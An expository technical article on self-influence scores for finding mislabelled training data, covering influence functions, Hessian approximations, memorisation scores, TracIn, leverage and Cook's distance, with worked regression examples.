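# Self-influence scores for finding harmful training examples, in convex models and in deep networks

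## Background: loss, curvature and the influence of one training example

Self-influence is a score that measures how much a training example affects a machine-learning model's error on that same example. Its main use is cleaning data. A supervised model learns from pairs of an input (a photograph, an email) and a label (cat, spam), and in any large collection some of the labels are wrong. Crowd workers make mistakes, and the crude rules often used to label text and images from the web also produce errors. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, observe that training sets have grown too large for people to curate. One of the sets they worked with, Paracrawl, holds 100 million examples for machine translation.

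A data set of 100 million sentence pairs is too large to read in full. Someone with a week to check it needs a ranking that puts the most likely errors near the top and doesn't require a clean answer key. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, suggested ranking examples by their influence on the model. The influence function comes from statistics, where Cook and others had used such diagnostics since the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. Those data sets were tiny. A 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg, for example, had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

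### Loss, gradient and curvature

Let the training set hold $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each a pair $z = (x, y)$ of input and label. The model has $p$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector $\theta$. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ is a number for how badly the model does on $z$ at that setting of the parameters: near zero when the model gives the recorded label a high probability, large when it is confident of something else. Training searches for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss small:

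$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

People usually picture the training loss as a landscape. Each point on the map is a setting of the parameters, the height of the ground is the loss at that setting, and training is a walk downhill.

The gradient of one example's loss, $g_z = \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$, lists the slope of that loss along each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, so $z$ pulls the parameters the opposite way, with a strength equal to the gradient's length. At the minimum of the total training loss, the pulls of all the examples sum to zero, though each pull need not be zero. An example that the model fits badly may still pull hard, with the other examples balancing it. Influence describes how that balance shifts when one pull grows slightly or disappears.

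How far it shifts depends on the curvature of the training loss. The Hessian, $H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla^2_\theta L(z_i, \theta)$, is the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of this loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. A short step in a high-curvature direction raises the loss sharply, but the parameters can move a long way in a low-curvature direction with little change in loss. When every eigenvalue is positive, $H$ is positive definite and the loss curves upward in every direction.

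A convex loss is shaped like a bowl. A straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum. Linear regression and logistic regression have convex losses. Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many local minima and saddle points, so training may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one, or before it reaches any minimum.

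Logistic regression makes a good concrete case, because everything can be written out. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, the model gives label $y$ the probability $\sigma(y\,\theta^\top x)$, and

$$L(z,\theta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\theta^\top x}\right), \qquad g_z = -\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\, y\, x,$$

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i\,(1 - q_i)\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the label $+1$ on example $i$.

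The factor $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded label. An example's gradient is therefore, up to sign, its input scaled by this probability. Each term of $H$ is a positive multiple of $x_i x_i^\top$, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the curvature is never negative and the loss is convex.

### Deriving the influence function

The most direct way to find out what an example does is to take it away. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters after training on everything and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training again without $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on the loss at some example $z'$ is

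$$L(z', \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z', \hat\theta).$$

Doing this for every example means training $n$ more models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason statisticians looked for a method that takes less computation. The influence function replaces retraining with a derivative. Koh and Liang derive it as follows.

Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss, and let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ be the new minimum, the $\theta$ that minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. At a minimum the slope is zero, so

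$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, and one can differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term gives the Hessian times the rate at which the minimum moves. The second gives the gradient of $z$, plus a piece that still carries a factor $\epsilon$ and vanishes at $\epsilon = 0$. What remains is

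$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} + g_z = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} g_z.$$

The parameters move in the direction in which $z$ pulls them, corrected for curvature: the inverse Hessian divides the pull by the eigenvalue along each eigenvector, so the same pull produces a long move along a valley floor and a short one against a steep wall. Koh and Liang describe $H^{-1}$ as measuring the resistance of the other training points. By the chain rule, the loss on another example $z'$ then changes at the rate

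$$\frac{dL(z', \hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\,g_{z'}^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

Removal is a special case. Each example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels $z$ exactly. Multiplying the rate by $-1/n$ gives the first-order estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$L(z', \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z', \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, g_{z'}^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

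In a model with one parameter, we can compare the estimate with the exact answer. Suppose the labels are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13, and the model predicts a single number $\theta$ for all of them with loss $\frac{1}{2}(y - \theta)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, $\theta = 5$, and its Hessian is 1. The gradient of the last example's loss is $5 - 13 = -8$, so the formula predicts that removing that example moves $\theta$ by $-8/5$, to 3.4. The true mean of the other four is 3. The formula also predicts that the removal lowers the loss on an example with label 3 by 3.2, while the actual decrease is 2. Both predictions have the right direction but only roughly the right size, because removing one example in five is not a small change. In this model the estimated shift is $(n-1)/n$ times the true shift, so the error is negligible once $n$ is in the thousands.

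Koh and Liang tested the influence estimate on a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, fitted to 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

They also tested the effect of leaving out the Hessian, using a model that tells 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 appears to help the model with a test 7, and every training 1 appears to hurt. This is an artefact that arises because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of any two images is never negative. With $H^{-1}$ included, many of the harmful images are 7s.

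### One sign convention

Papers disagree about the sign. From here on, the influence of $z$ on $z'$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = g_{z'}^\top H^{-1} g_z,$$

and a positive value means that removing $z$ would *raise* the loss on $z'$. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use the same sign. Koh and Liang put a minus in front, because they report the effect of adding weight, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, follow them: in both papers a positive value marks an example that harms the prediction on $z'$. The scale varies too. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write the extra weight as $\epsilon/n$, so that removal is $\epsilon = -1$. None of this alters the size order of the scores, but a reader who ranks from the top in one paper may need to rank from the bottom in another.

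Setting $z' = z$ gives the self-influence of $z$, which is positive under this sign convention whenever $H$ is positive definite and the gradient is not zero. Summing $\mathcal{I}(z, z')$ over held-out examples $z'$ gives the influence of $z$ on held-out loss, which can have either sign.

### What the derivation assumes

The calculation treats $\hat\theta$ as an exact minimum. If training stops early, the gradient of the training loss at $\hat\theta$ is not zero. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum this gradient adds roughly the same shift to the predicted parameter change for every example, which leaves the part that depends on $z$ largely unchanged.

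The loss must also have two derivatives, a condition that even a convex model can fail to meet. A linear support vector machine trains on the hinge loss, which consists of two straight segments that meet at a kink. The second derivative is zero on both segments, so it does not indicate how near an example lies to the kink. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to such a model, it considerably overstated the effect of removing an example. They then smoothed the kink very slightly for the calculation, without changing the trained model, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

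Finally, $H$ must be positive definite. If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss is flat in that direction, so the minimum is not unique and $H$ has no inverse. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss curves downward in that direction and $\hat\theta$ is not a minimum. Neural networks usually violate these conditions, as Sindlinger and colleagues note. The standard fix is damping, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian and inverts $H + \lambda I$ instead. This raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$, so the inverse exists as long as $\lambda$ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Damping is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty to the loss, centred on the current parameters. The score therefore describes a slightly different loss, and influence shrinks most along the flattest directions.

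### The cost of the inverse Hessian

Forming $H$ takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ more. For the digit model above, $H$ has about 61 million entries, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory. The language models that Sindlinger and colleagues study have on the order of $10^8$ parameters, so their Hessian would have on the order of $10^{16}$ entries and take up about 40 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

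Software can compute $H^{-1}v$ for any vector $v$ without forming the Hessian. Automatic differentiation multiplies a single example's contribution to the Hessian by $v$ with about as much computation as one gradient, and an iterative solver can build $H^{-1}v$ from many such products. Koh and Liang solve once for $H^{-1}g_{z'}$ and then take its inner product with every training gradient, which makes it practical to compute the influences on a single test example. For self-influence, an iterative method needs a separate solve for each of the $n$ examples, because the vector on each side of $H^{-1}$ is the example's own gradient. This is a strong reason to prefer a curvature estimate that one can fit once and reuse.

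Most of the scores in use rest on one of these approximations:

- LiSSA, from *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016), is an iterative method that its inventors designed for convex problems. It improves a guess at $H^{-1}v$ step by step, with a random sample of the data standing in for the full Hessian at each step.
- Arnoldi iteration, in the version of Schioppa and colleagues, finds the few directions in which the curvature is largest in absolute value and inverts the Hessian only there. They ran it on networks with up to 300 million parameters.
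- DataInf, by Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, replaces the inverse of an average of matrices with the average of their inverses. The two are not equal, but the second has a simple closed formula.
- K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer of a network separately and builds its block of the curvature matrix out of two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC adds a correction to the eigenvalues, and according to *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) it has carried influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters.

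K-FAC and EK-FAC start from the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the parameters, so it has no negative eigenvalues. *LoRIF* (2026) lists several recent papers that use the damped Gauss-Newton matrix for deep models.

It is unclear how much a more accurate approximation of the curvature improves influence scores. Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and found that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better scores. Most of the degradation in the scores came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. Sindlinger and colleagues saw almost no benefit from the same correction in a language model. On average, 56.1 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences had the grammatical feature they were looking for with EK-FAC, compared with 55.9 per cent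 with K-FAC. Their test is less sensitive to errors in the scores, since the right kind of sentence can stay in the top ten even when individual scores change.

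## What self-influence measures, and which scores go by that name

Self-influence is the effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. Researchers measure it in at least four ways, and the names overlap. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call it self-influence. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, call it memorisation, and the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* uses the same term. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) also uses the term memorisation but computes it with influence functions. Below, "memorisation score" means only the version that Feldman and Zhang define by retraining.

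### Retraining with and without the example

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a training algorithm, $S$ the training set and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$. Feldman and Zhang's score is

$$\text{mem}(\mathcal{A}, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim \mathcal{A}(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim \mathcal{A}(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h$ is a trained model. The probabilities run over the randomness in training, such as the starting parameters, so the score describes a training procedure and not one particular model. It counts correct predictions, where the other scores use the loss. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, write the same definition with any measure of performance. With the negative of the loss as that measure, it becomes the average leave-one-out effect of an example on its own loss.

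Deep networks usually fit nearly all their training labels, so the first probability is close to 1. The score is then roughly the chance that the model would get the example's label wrong if it hadn't trained on that example.

Computing memorisation scores directly is impractical for large datasets, because estimating each score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per example, or 5 million runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead train a few thousand models, each on a random 70 per cent of the data. For every example, they compare the models that trained on it with those that did not, so each run contributes to every score. They used 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. Strictly, this method estimates an example's average memorisation score when training on 70 per cent of the data.

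As a shortcut, they also tried keeping the features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retraining only its last layer. This gave 38 examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. Most of the memorisation was in the layers they had kept fixed, so a self-influence score also depends on which parameters it covers.

### The influence-function estimate

The influence-function version needs one trained model and no retraining:

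$$\mathcal{I}(z, z) = g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

Self-influence divided by $n$ estimates how much the loss on $z$ would rise if $z$ were removed from the training set. Koh and Liang used self-influence to decide which emails to recheck in a spam data set, assuming that whoever cleans the data has no test set.

In the earlier example, the model predicts a single number for the labels 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13. The fitted value is 5 and the Hessian is 1, so the self-influences are the squared gradients: 9, 4, 4, 1 and 64. The formula predicts that removing the 13 raises the loss on it by 64/5, or 12.8. The true rise is 18, from 32 to 50. For the 4, the formula predicts a rise of 0.2 and the true rise is 0.28. The formula underestimates the rises but ranks the examples correctly.

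If $H$ has eigenvectors $e_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, the score is

$$g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z = \sum_k \frac{(e_k^\top g_z)^2}{\lambda_k},$$

which cannot be negative when every eigenvalue is positive. The exact leave-one-out effect of an example on its own loss cannot be negative either, and here the argument needs no curvature at all. The parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$ minimise the loss on the other examples, so that loss is at least as high at $\hat\theta$. If the loss on $z$ were also higher at $\hat\theta$ than at $\hat\theta_{-z}$, the total would be higher there too, and $\hat\theta$ would not be the minimum of the total. Removing an example therefore never improves the model's fit to that example, provided that training finds the global minimum both times. Training a neural network gives no such guarantee, and a negative eigenvalue can make the estimate negative as well.

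### TracIn: adding up the training steps

Pruthi and colleagues' method, TracIn, follows the training run itself. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, takes an example, computes the gradient of its loss and moves the parameters a short way downhill. With learning rate $\eta_t$, a step on $z$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

To first order, the loss on any other example $z'$ changes by its own gradient times the step:

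$$L(z', \theta_{t+1}) \approx L(z', \theta_t) + \nabla L(z', \theta_t)^\top (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t).$$

Substituting the step into this gives the fall in loss:

$$L(z', \theta_t) - L(z', \theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

The formula's error is of order $\eta_t^2$. In the one-number model at $\theta = 5$, a step on an example with label 13 and a learning rate of 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 5.8. The loss on that example falls by 6.08, while the formula predicts 6.4.

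Summing over all the steps that used $z$ gives its TracIn influence on $z'$. When training uses batches of $b$ examples, each example in the batch gets a $1/b$ share of the step. If each step uses one example, and we add up the actual falls in loss instead of their first-order estimates, the influences of all the training examples on $z'$ sum exactly to the total fall in its loss over the run.

Replaying every step would be impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues use $k$ checkpoints, saved copies of the parameters $\theta_{t_1}, \dots, \theta_{t_k}$. With $z' = z$, the score becomes

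$$\text{TracIn}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \,\lVert \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}) \rVert^2.$$

This score estimates how far the training steps on an example lowered the loss on that example. It does not compare this with a run trained without the example, in which other examples might have lowered its loss just as far. An ordinary photograph of a cat also has a large gradient early in training, before the model has learned what cats look like, and those early checkpoints add to its score.

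Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix in the influence-function score $g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z$ gives the squared length of the gradient. TracIn adds up this quantity over several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. Leaving out curvature can matter a great deal. If two examples have gradients of length 1, one along a direction with curvature 100 and the other along a direction with curvature 0.01, their squared gradient lengths are equal, but their influence-function scores are 0.01 and 100. However, TracIn doesn't require inverting a matrix or training the model to an exact minimum, and its self-influence is never negative in any model. Usynin and colleagues caution that gradient lengths often correlate with memorisation but do not measure it directly.

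### The leverage form

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, give the name self-influence to

$$\text{SI}(z) = \phi(z)^\top Q^{-1} \phi(z).$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is a vector of features, which for a neural network is the gradient of its output. The matrix $Q$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the training set, with a little damping added to the diagonal. They point out that this score is what statisticians call leverage. It measures how far an example's features lie from the rest, giving more weight to distance in directions where the data vary little.

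They take the setup from TRAK, a method for tracing predictions to training data. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the network as linear near its trained parameters, and the gradient of the output then does the job that the input $x$ does in logistic regression. That correspondence makes it easy to see what the leverage form leaves out. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, and let the output be $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, and its derivative with respect to $f$ is $-(1-p)$. By the chain rule $g_z = -(1-p)\,\phi(z)$, so

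$$g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z = (1-p)^2\; \phi(z)^\top H^{-1} \phi(z).$$

The factor $1-p$ is the size of the residual, the gap between the recorded label and the model's prediction. The leverage form drops this factor and replaces $H$ with $Q$. Changing the matrix matters less than dropping the factor. In the Gauss-Newton approximation, $H$ is $Q$ without the damping and with each term weighted by $p(1-p)$. Park and colleagues, who kept the factor $1-p$, found that such weights had little effect on their scores.

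Without the residual, the label can affect the score only through $\phi$. With two classes, $\phi$ effectively does not depend on the label. Park and colleagues use the network's raw output in that case, which depends only on the input. If one uses the log-odds of the recorded label instead, flipping the label reverses the sign of $\phi$, and the sign cancels in the product. In a linear model, $\phi$ is the input, so if labels are flipped at random, the flipped examples have the same spread of scores as the others, and ranking by leverage finds them no better than chance. In a deeper network, the labels can still affect $\phi$ through the trained parameters.

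With more than two classes, $\phi$ depends on the recorded label, because it is the gradient of that label's output. A cat photograph labeled "truck" combines cat features with the truck output, a rare pairing that can score high even without the residual.

Li and colleagues call $\phi$ the gradient of the network's output in their main text, but define it as the gradient of the loss in their appendix on implementation. With the loss gradient, $\phi(z) = g_z$, so the score includes the residual again and becomes $g_z^\top Q^{-1} g_z$. This is similar to the influence-function version, but with the covariance of the gradients in place of the Hessian.

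The difference matters for their experiment, in which the score was good at finding corrupted labels in CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. They trained only the last layer of a network, on frozen features from ImageNet. Those features cannot reflect the corrupted labels, so the result supports the loss-gradient score and not leverage in feature space. They explain the result by saying that mislabelled points lie in sparse regions of feature space, but that doesn't hold for random flips, which change the label without moving the input.

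### Self-influence and influence on held-out loss

A high self-influence means that the model would fit the example worse if it were trained without it. The score doesn't measure how removing the example would affect the model's performance on anything else, which could improve or worsen depending on what one measures.

In the one-number model, the example with label 13 has a gradient of $-8$ and a self-influence of 64. Suppose the held-out data consist of one example with label 3, whose gradient is $5 - 3 = 2$. The influence on held-out loss is $2 \times (-8) = -16$, so removing the 13 lowers that loss. If the held-out label is 12 instead, the gradient is $-7$ and the influence is $+56$, so removing the 13 raises the loss. The self-influence is 64 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the held-out data.

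Still, the two are not unrelated. When $H$ is positive definite, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\mathcal{I}(z, z')| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathcal{I}(z, z)\;\mathcal{I}(z', z')}.$$

An example with low self-influence therefore has little estimated effect on any held-out example with ordinary self-influence. A high score allows a large effect but does not determine whether it is helpful or harmful. Li and colleagues use the same inequality to bound how much influence scores can shift when the training data change.

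### Four kinds of example

High scores are worth flagging because they suggest that little else in the training data supports the example's label. If other examples support the label, removing this one changes the model's prediction little, but if none do, the model predicts the label only because it trained on this example. Pruthi and colleagues say that a mislabelled example tends to be a strong "proponent" of itself, because training on it lowers the loss on its own wrong label and training on most other examples does not.

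Suppose someone mislabels a clear photograph of a cat as "car" in a training set with thousands of correctly labelled cats. A network that fits all its training labels predicts "car" for this photograph, but a network trained without it almost never would, so the memorisation score is near 1. The gradient-based scores are also high, as long as the model has not yet fitted the wrong label. Leverage computed from the image alone is low because the picture is ordinary.

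**A rare but correct example.** The training set contains one hairless cat, correctly labelled, and a model trained without it mistakes it for a dog. The cat's memorisation score is also near 1, but removing it would make the model worse on other hairless cats. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that when rare cases make up a good part of the data, a model may have to memorise them to come close to the best possible accuracy. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports a similar later proof for examples that resemble no others in the training set, but adds that the result may not apply to typical data sets. Usynin and colleagues stress that, during training, a useful example of this sort is statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one.

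Koh and Liang's training set for telling dogs from fish included a photograph of a dog and a fish together. Their model gave this photograph's label a probability of 77 per cent, the lowest in the training set; the next lowest was 90 per cent. The residuals are 0.23 and 0.10, so if the two images have equal leverage, the ambiguous one has about five times the self-influence. Its label isn't wrong, so a reviewer would have nothing to correct. Feldman and Zhang also found highly ambiguous images among those with memorisation scores near 1, along with atypical and mislabelled ones.

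Suppose the cat image labelled "car" appears twice in the training set. If one copy is removed, the other still teaches the model to predict "car", so each copy's memorisation score drops to about zero. Feldman and Zhang's estimator gives each copy about 0.3 instead, because a model trained without one copy also lacks the other about 30 per cent of the time. With three copies, each scores about 0.09. Pruthi and colleagues consider the drop in score for duplicates a weakness of leave-one-out measures, since the copies together do influence the model. TracIn still counts each copy's own training steps, though the gradients shrink sooner when two copies push the model in the same direction.

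Language models reproduce a text more readily the more often it appears in the training data, whereas in retraining studies the memorisation score falls with repetition. Usynin and colleagues describe this apparent disagreement. The two lines of work measure different things. A sentence that occurs a hundred times is easy to extract from the model, but deleting any one copy makes almost no difference.

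## Why a lone outlier stands out in a linear or convex model

In a linear model, a wrong value lies away from the fit but also pulls the fit towards itself, which narrows the gap between them. Self-influence combines the size of the gap with the strength of the pull. For least-squares regression, both the score and the exact effect of removing an example have closed forms, so a reader can compare them by hand.

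### Residual times leverage

Let the model predict $\theta^\top x$ for an example with inputs $x$ and recorded value $y$. The residual is $r = y - \theta^\top x$ and the loss is $r^2/2$. The gradient of that loss is $-r\,x$. The Hessian is $X^\top X / n$, where $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the inputs of the $n$ training examples. Self-influence is therefore

$$g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z = r^2\, x^\top \left(\tfrac{1}{n}X^\top X\right)^{-1} x = n\, r^2 h, \qquad h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

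Dividing by $n$ gives $r^2 h$, the first-order estimate of how much the loss on the example would rise without it.

The quantity $h$ is the example's leverage. If the recorded value goes up by 1 and we fit the model again, the fitted value at that example goes up by $h$, which lies between 0 and 1. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015), a set of course notes on outliers in regression, connects this to geometry. With one input and an intercept,

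$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2},$$

so leverage grows as an example moves away from the mean input. The leverages always sum to $p$, the number of fitted coefficients, so their average is $p/n$.

A point far from the rest can still have almost no self-influence. The Carnegie Mellon notes fit a line with slope 1.96 to a cloud of points. Adding a point with extreme coordinates that falls on the line changes the slope only to 2.00, while adding a point well off the line, though each of its coordinates is ordinary, changes it to 1.69. Similarly, when Koh and Liang left the residual factor out of the influence formula for a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, many training images appeared influential although their true influence was close to zero.

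### The exact effect of removal

For least squares, we can find the model's prediction at $x$ after removing the example without fitting anything again. Call that prediction $m_-$ and the original fitted value $m$. Now keep the example in the data, but change its recorded value from $y$ to $m_-$. The model fitted without the example already passes through this new point, so adding the point doesn't move it, and the refitted value at $x$ is $m_-$. The recorded value has changed by $m_- - y$, so by the definition of leverage the fitted value has changed by $h$ times as much:

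$$m_- = m + h\,(m_- - y), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad y - m_- = \frac{r}{1-h}.$$

This is the leave-one-out residual, the error on the example when the model has not trained on it. The exact rise in the example's loss follows:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r}{1-h}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{2}r^2 \;=\; r^2 h \cdot \frac{1 - h/2}{(1-h)^2}.$$

The last factor is never below 1, so the first-order score $r^2h$ always understates the rise. At a leverage of 0.01 the true rise is 1.5 per cent larger than the score, and at 0.6 it is more than four times as large.

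### Five points and one error

Take five examples with inputs $-2, -1, 0, 1, 2$ and recorded values $-2, -1, 0, 1, -2$. The first four lie on the line $y = x$. The last value should be 2, but someone entered it with the wrong sign. Least squares gives the line $-0.8 + 0.2x$, much flatter than $y = x$.

| $x$ | $y$ | Fitted value | Residual $r$ | Leverage $h$ | $r^2h$ | Exact rise in own loss | Cook's distance |
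|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.384 | 1.68 | 0.56 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.128 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.768 | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0.6 | 1.536 | 6.72 | 2.25 |

Penn State's *Influential Points* defines an outlier as an observation whose recorded value is very different from the model's prediction. By that definition, the wrong point is no more of an outlier than the correct point at $x = 1$, since both miss the line by 1.6. The wrong point has pulled the line down towards itself and away from its neighbour. But the wrong point has twice the leverage, so its $r^2h$ is also twice as large.

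Removing the outlier leaves four points on $y = x$. The model then predicts 2 where the recorded value is $-2$, an error of 4, which matches $1.6/0.4$. The loss on the outlier rises by 6.72, from 1.28 to 8, whereas the first-order score is 1.536.

Part of the shortfall comes from the Hessian, which still includes the wrong point's own contribution. The point has a leverage of 0.6, so it supplies more than half of the curvature that limits the estimated effect of removing it. The formula therefore estimates that the prediction at $x = 2$ moves by only 0.96, when it actually moves by 2.4. The formula also multiplies this estimate by the initial slope of the loss, 1.6, although the slope rises to 4 as the prediction moves away.

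The understatement varies from point to point, so it can change the ranking. The correct point at $x = -2$ ranks second by exact removal, with a rise of 1.68, but third by $r^2h$, behind the point at $x = 1$. The same point ranks first either way, which is what matters to someone looking for one error.

Suppose the same mistake of 4 units falls in the middle of the data, so the value at $x = 0$ is $-4$ and the other four are correct. The fit is now $-0.8 + x$. The wrong point has a residual of $-3.2$ and every other point has a residual of 0.8, so the residual alone is enough to find the error. The wrong point's $r^2h$ is 2.048, which is higher than for the same mistake at the edge, but the exact rise in loss is 2.88, which is lower than at the edge. In general, if an example is off by $d$ from what the other data predict, its residual is $d(1-h)$ and its first-order score is $d^2 h (1-h)^2$.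 For a fixed $d$, this score increases with leverage up to $h = 1/3$ and then falls towards zero, while the exact rise in loss never falls as leverage grows.

### Cook's distance

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, started from the practical problem of choosing which observations to try deleting when each has both a residual and a leverage. Cook's distance measures how far all the fitted coefficients move when one observation goes. In terms of the fitted values $\hat m$, with $\hat m_{-i}$ for those after deletion,

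$$D_i = \frac{\lVert \hat m - \hat m_{-i} \rVert^2}{p\,s^2} = \frac{r_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the sum of squared residuals divided by $n - p$. Koh and Liang take the general formula for the parameter shift, $-H^{-1}g_z$, from a later book, Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

Cook's distance measures how much removing an example changes all the predictions, and self-influence measures how much it changes the loss on that example. In least squares, the two are almost the same quantity. When an example is removed from training, its own loss rises by $p\,s^2 D_i\,(1 - h_i/2)$, where $D_i$ is its Cook's distance. Since $p$ and $s^2$ are the same for the whole data set and $1 - h_i/2$ lies between a half and 1, the two rankings can disagree only about examples whose scores are within a factor of two of each other.

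Cook also proved that removing an observation changes the prediction at its own inputs at least as much as the prediction anywhere else, if each change is divided by the standard error of the prediction there. This helps justify looking at an example's own prediction, because a small scaled change there rules out a larger one elsewhere.

The 1977 paper describes four hypothetical observations with leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and residuals that grow as the leverage falls. Cook chose them so that their distances are all equal. The two with the lowest leverage have residuals large enough for a statistician to reject their recorded values as outliers. The other two do not, but Cook suggests that they may matter because their inputs are unusual. The first-order score varies widely across the four: with $s^2 = 1$, $r^2h$ runs from 0.09 for the observation with the highest leverage to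 5.06 for the one with the lowest. Scoring large residuals higher is partly useful for finding wrong labels, but it is a fault when a wrong value has so much leverage that its own residual nearly vanishes.

Real data can show the same reordering. Cook analysed a data set that relates US employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1951, which Cook notes was the first full year of the Korean War, had the largest distance, 0.61, although 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error and 1962 had the highest leverage. Based on the residuals and leverages that Cook lists, $r^2h$ is about $0.72\,s^2$ for 1956 and $0.64\,s^2$ for 1951, so the first-order score also ranks 1956 above 1951. With 16 observations and 7 coefficients, the average leverage is 0.44, which is too high for a first-order estimate to be reliable.

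The threshold for a worrying distance is partly a matter of convention. Cook compares each distance with the confidence regions for the coefficients, and would like the estimate to stay well inside the 10 per cent region when any one point is deleted. In the five-point example, deleting the wrong point moves the estimate to the edge of roughly the 75 per cent region, compared with about the 38 per cent region for the correct point at $x = -2$ and about the 28 per cent region for the correct point at $x = 1$. A fixed cut-off of 10 per cent would therefore flag three of the five points, two of them correct, whereas ranking the points by distance puts the error first.

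### Logistic regression

The same product appears in logistic regression, where the residual $r$ is one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded label:

$$g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z = r^2\; x^\top H^{-1} x.$$

If the model gives an email's recorded label a probability of 0.02, $r^2$ is 0.96. For a second email with the same input but a probability of 0.95, $r^2$ is 0.0025, so the first email scores 384 times as high. But $r$ cannot exceed 1, so when the model gives two recorded labels probabilities near 0, their residuals are nearly equal and the order of their scores depends mostly on $x^\top H^{-1}x$.

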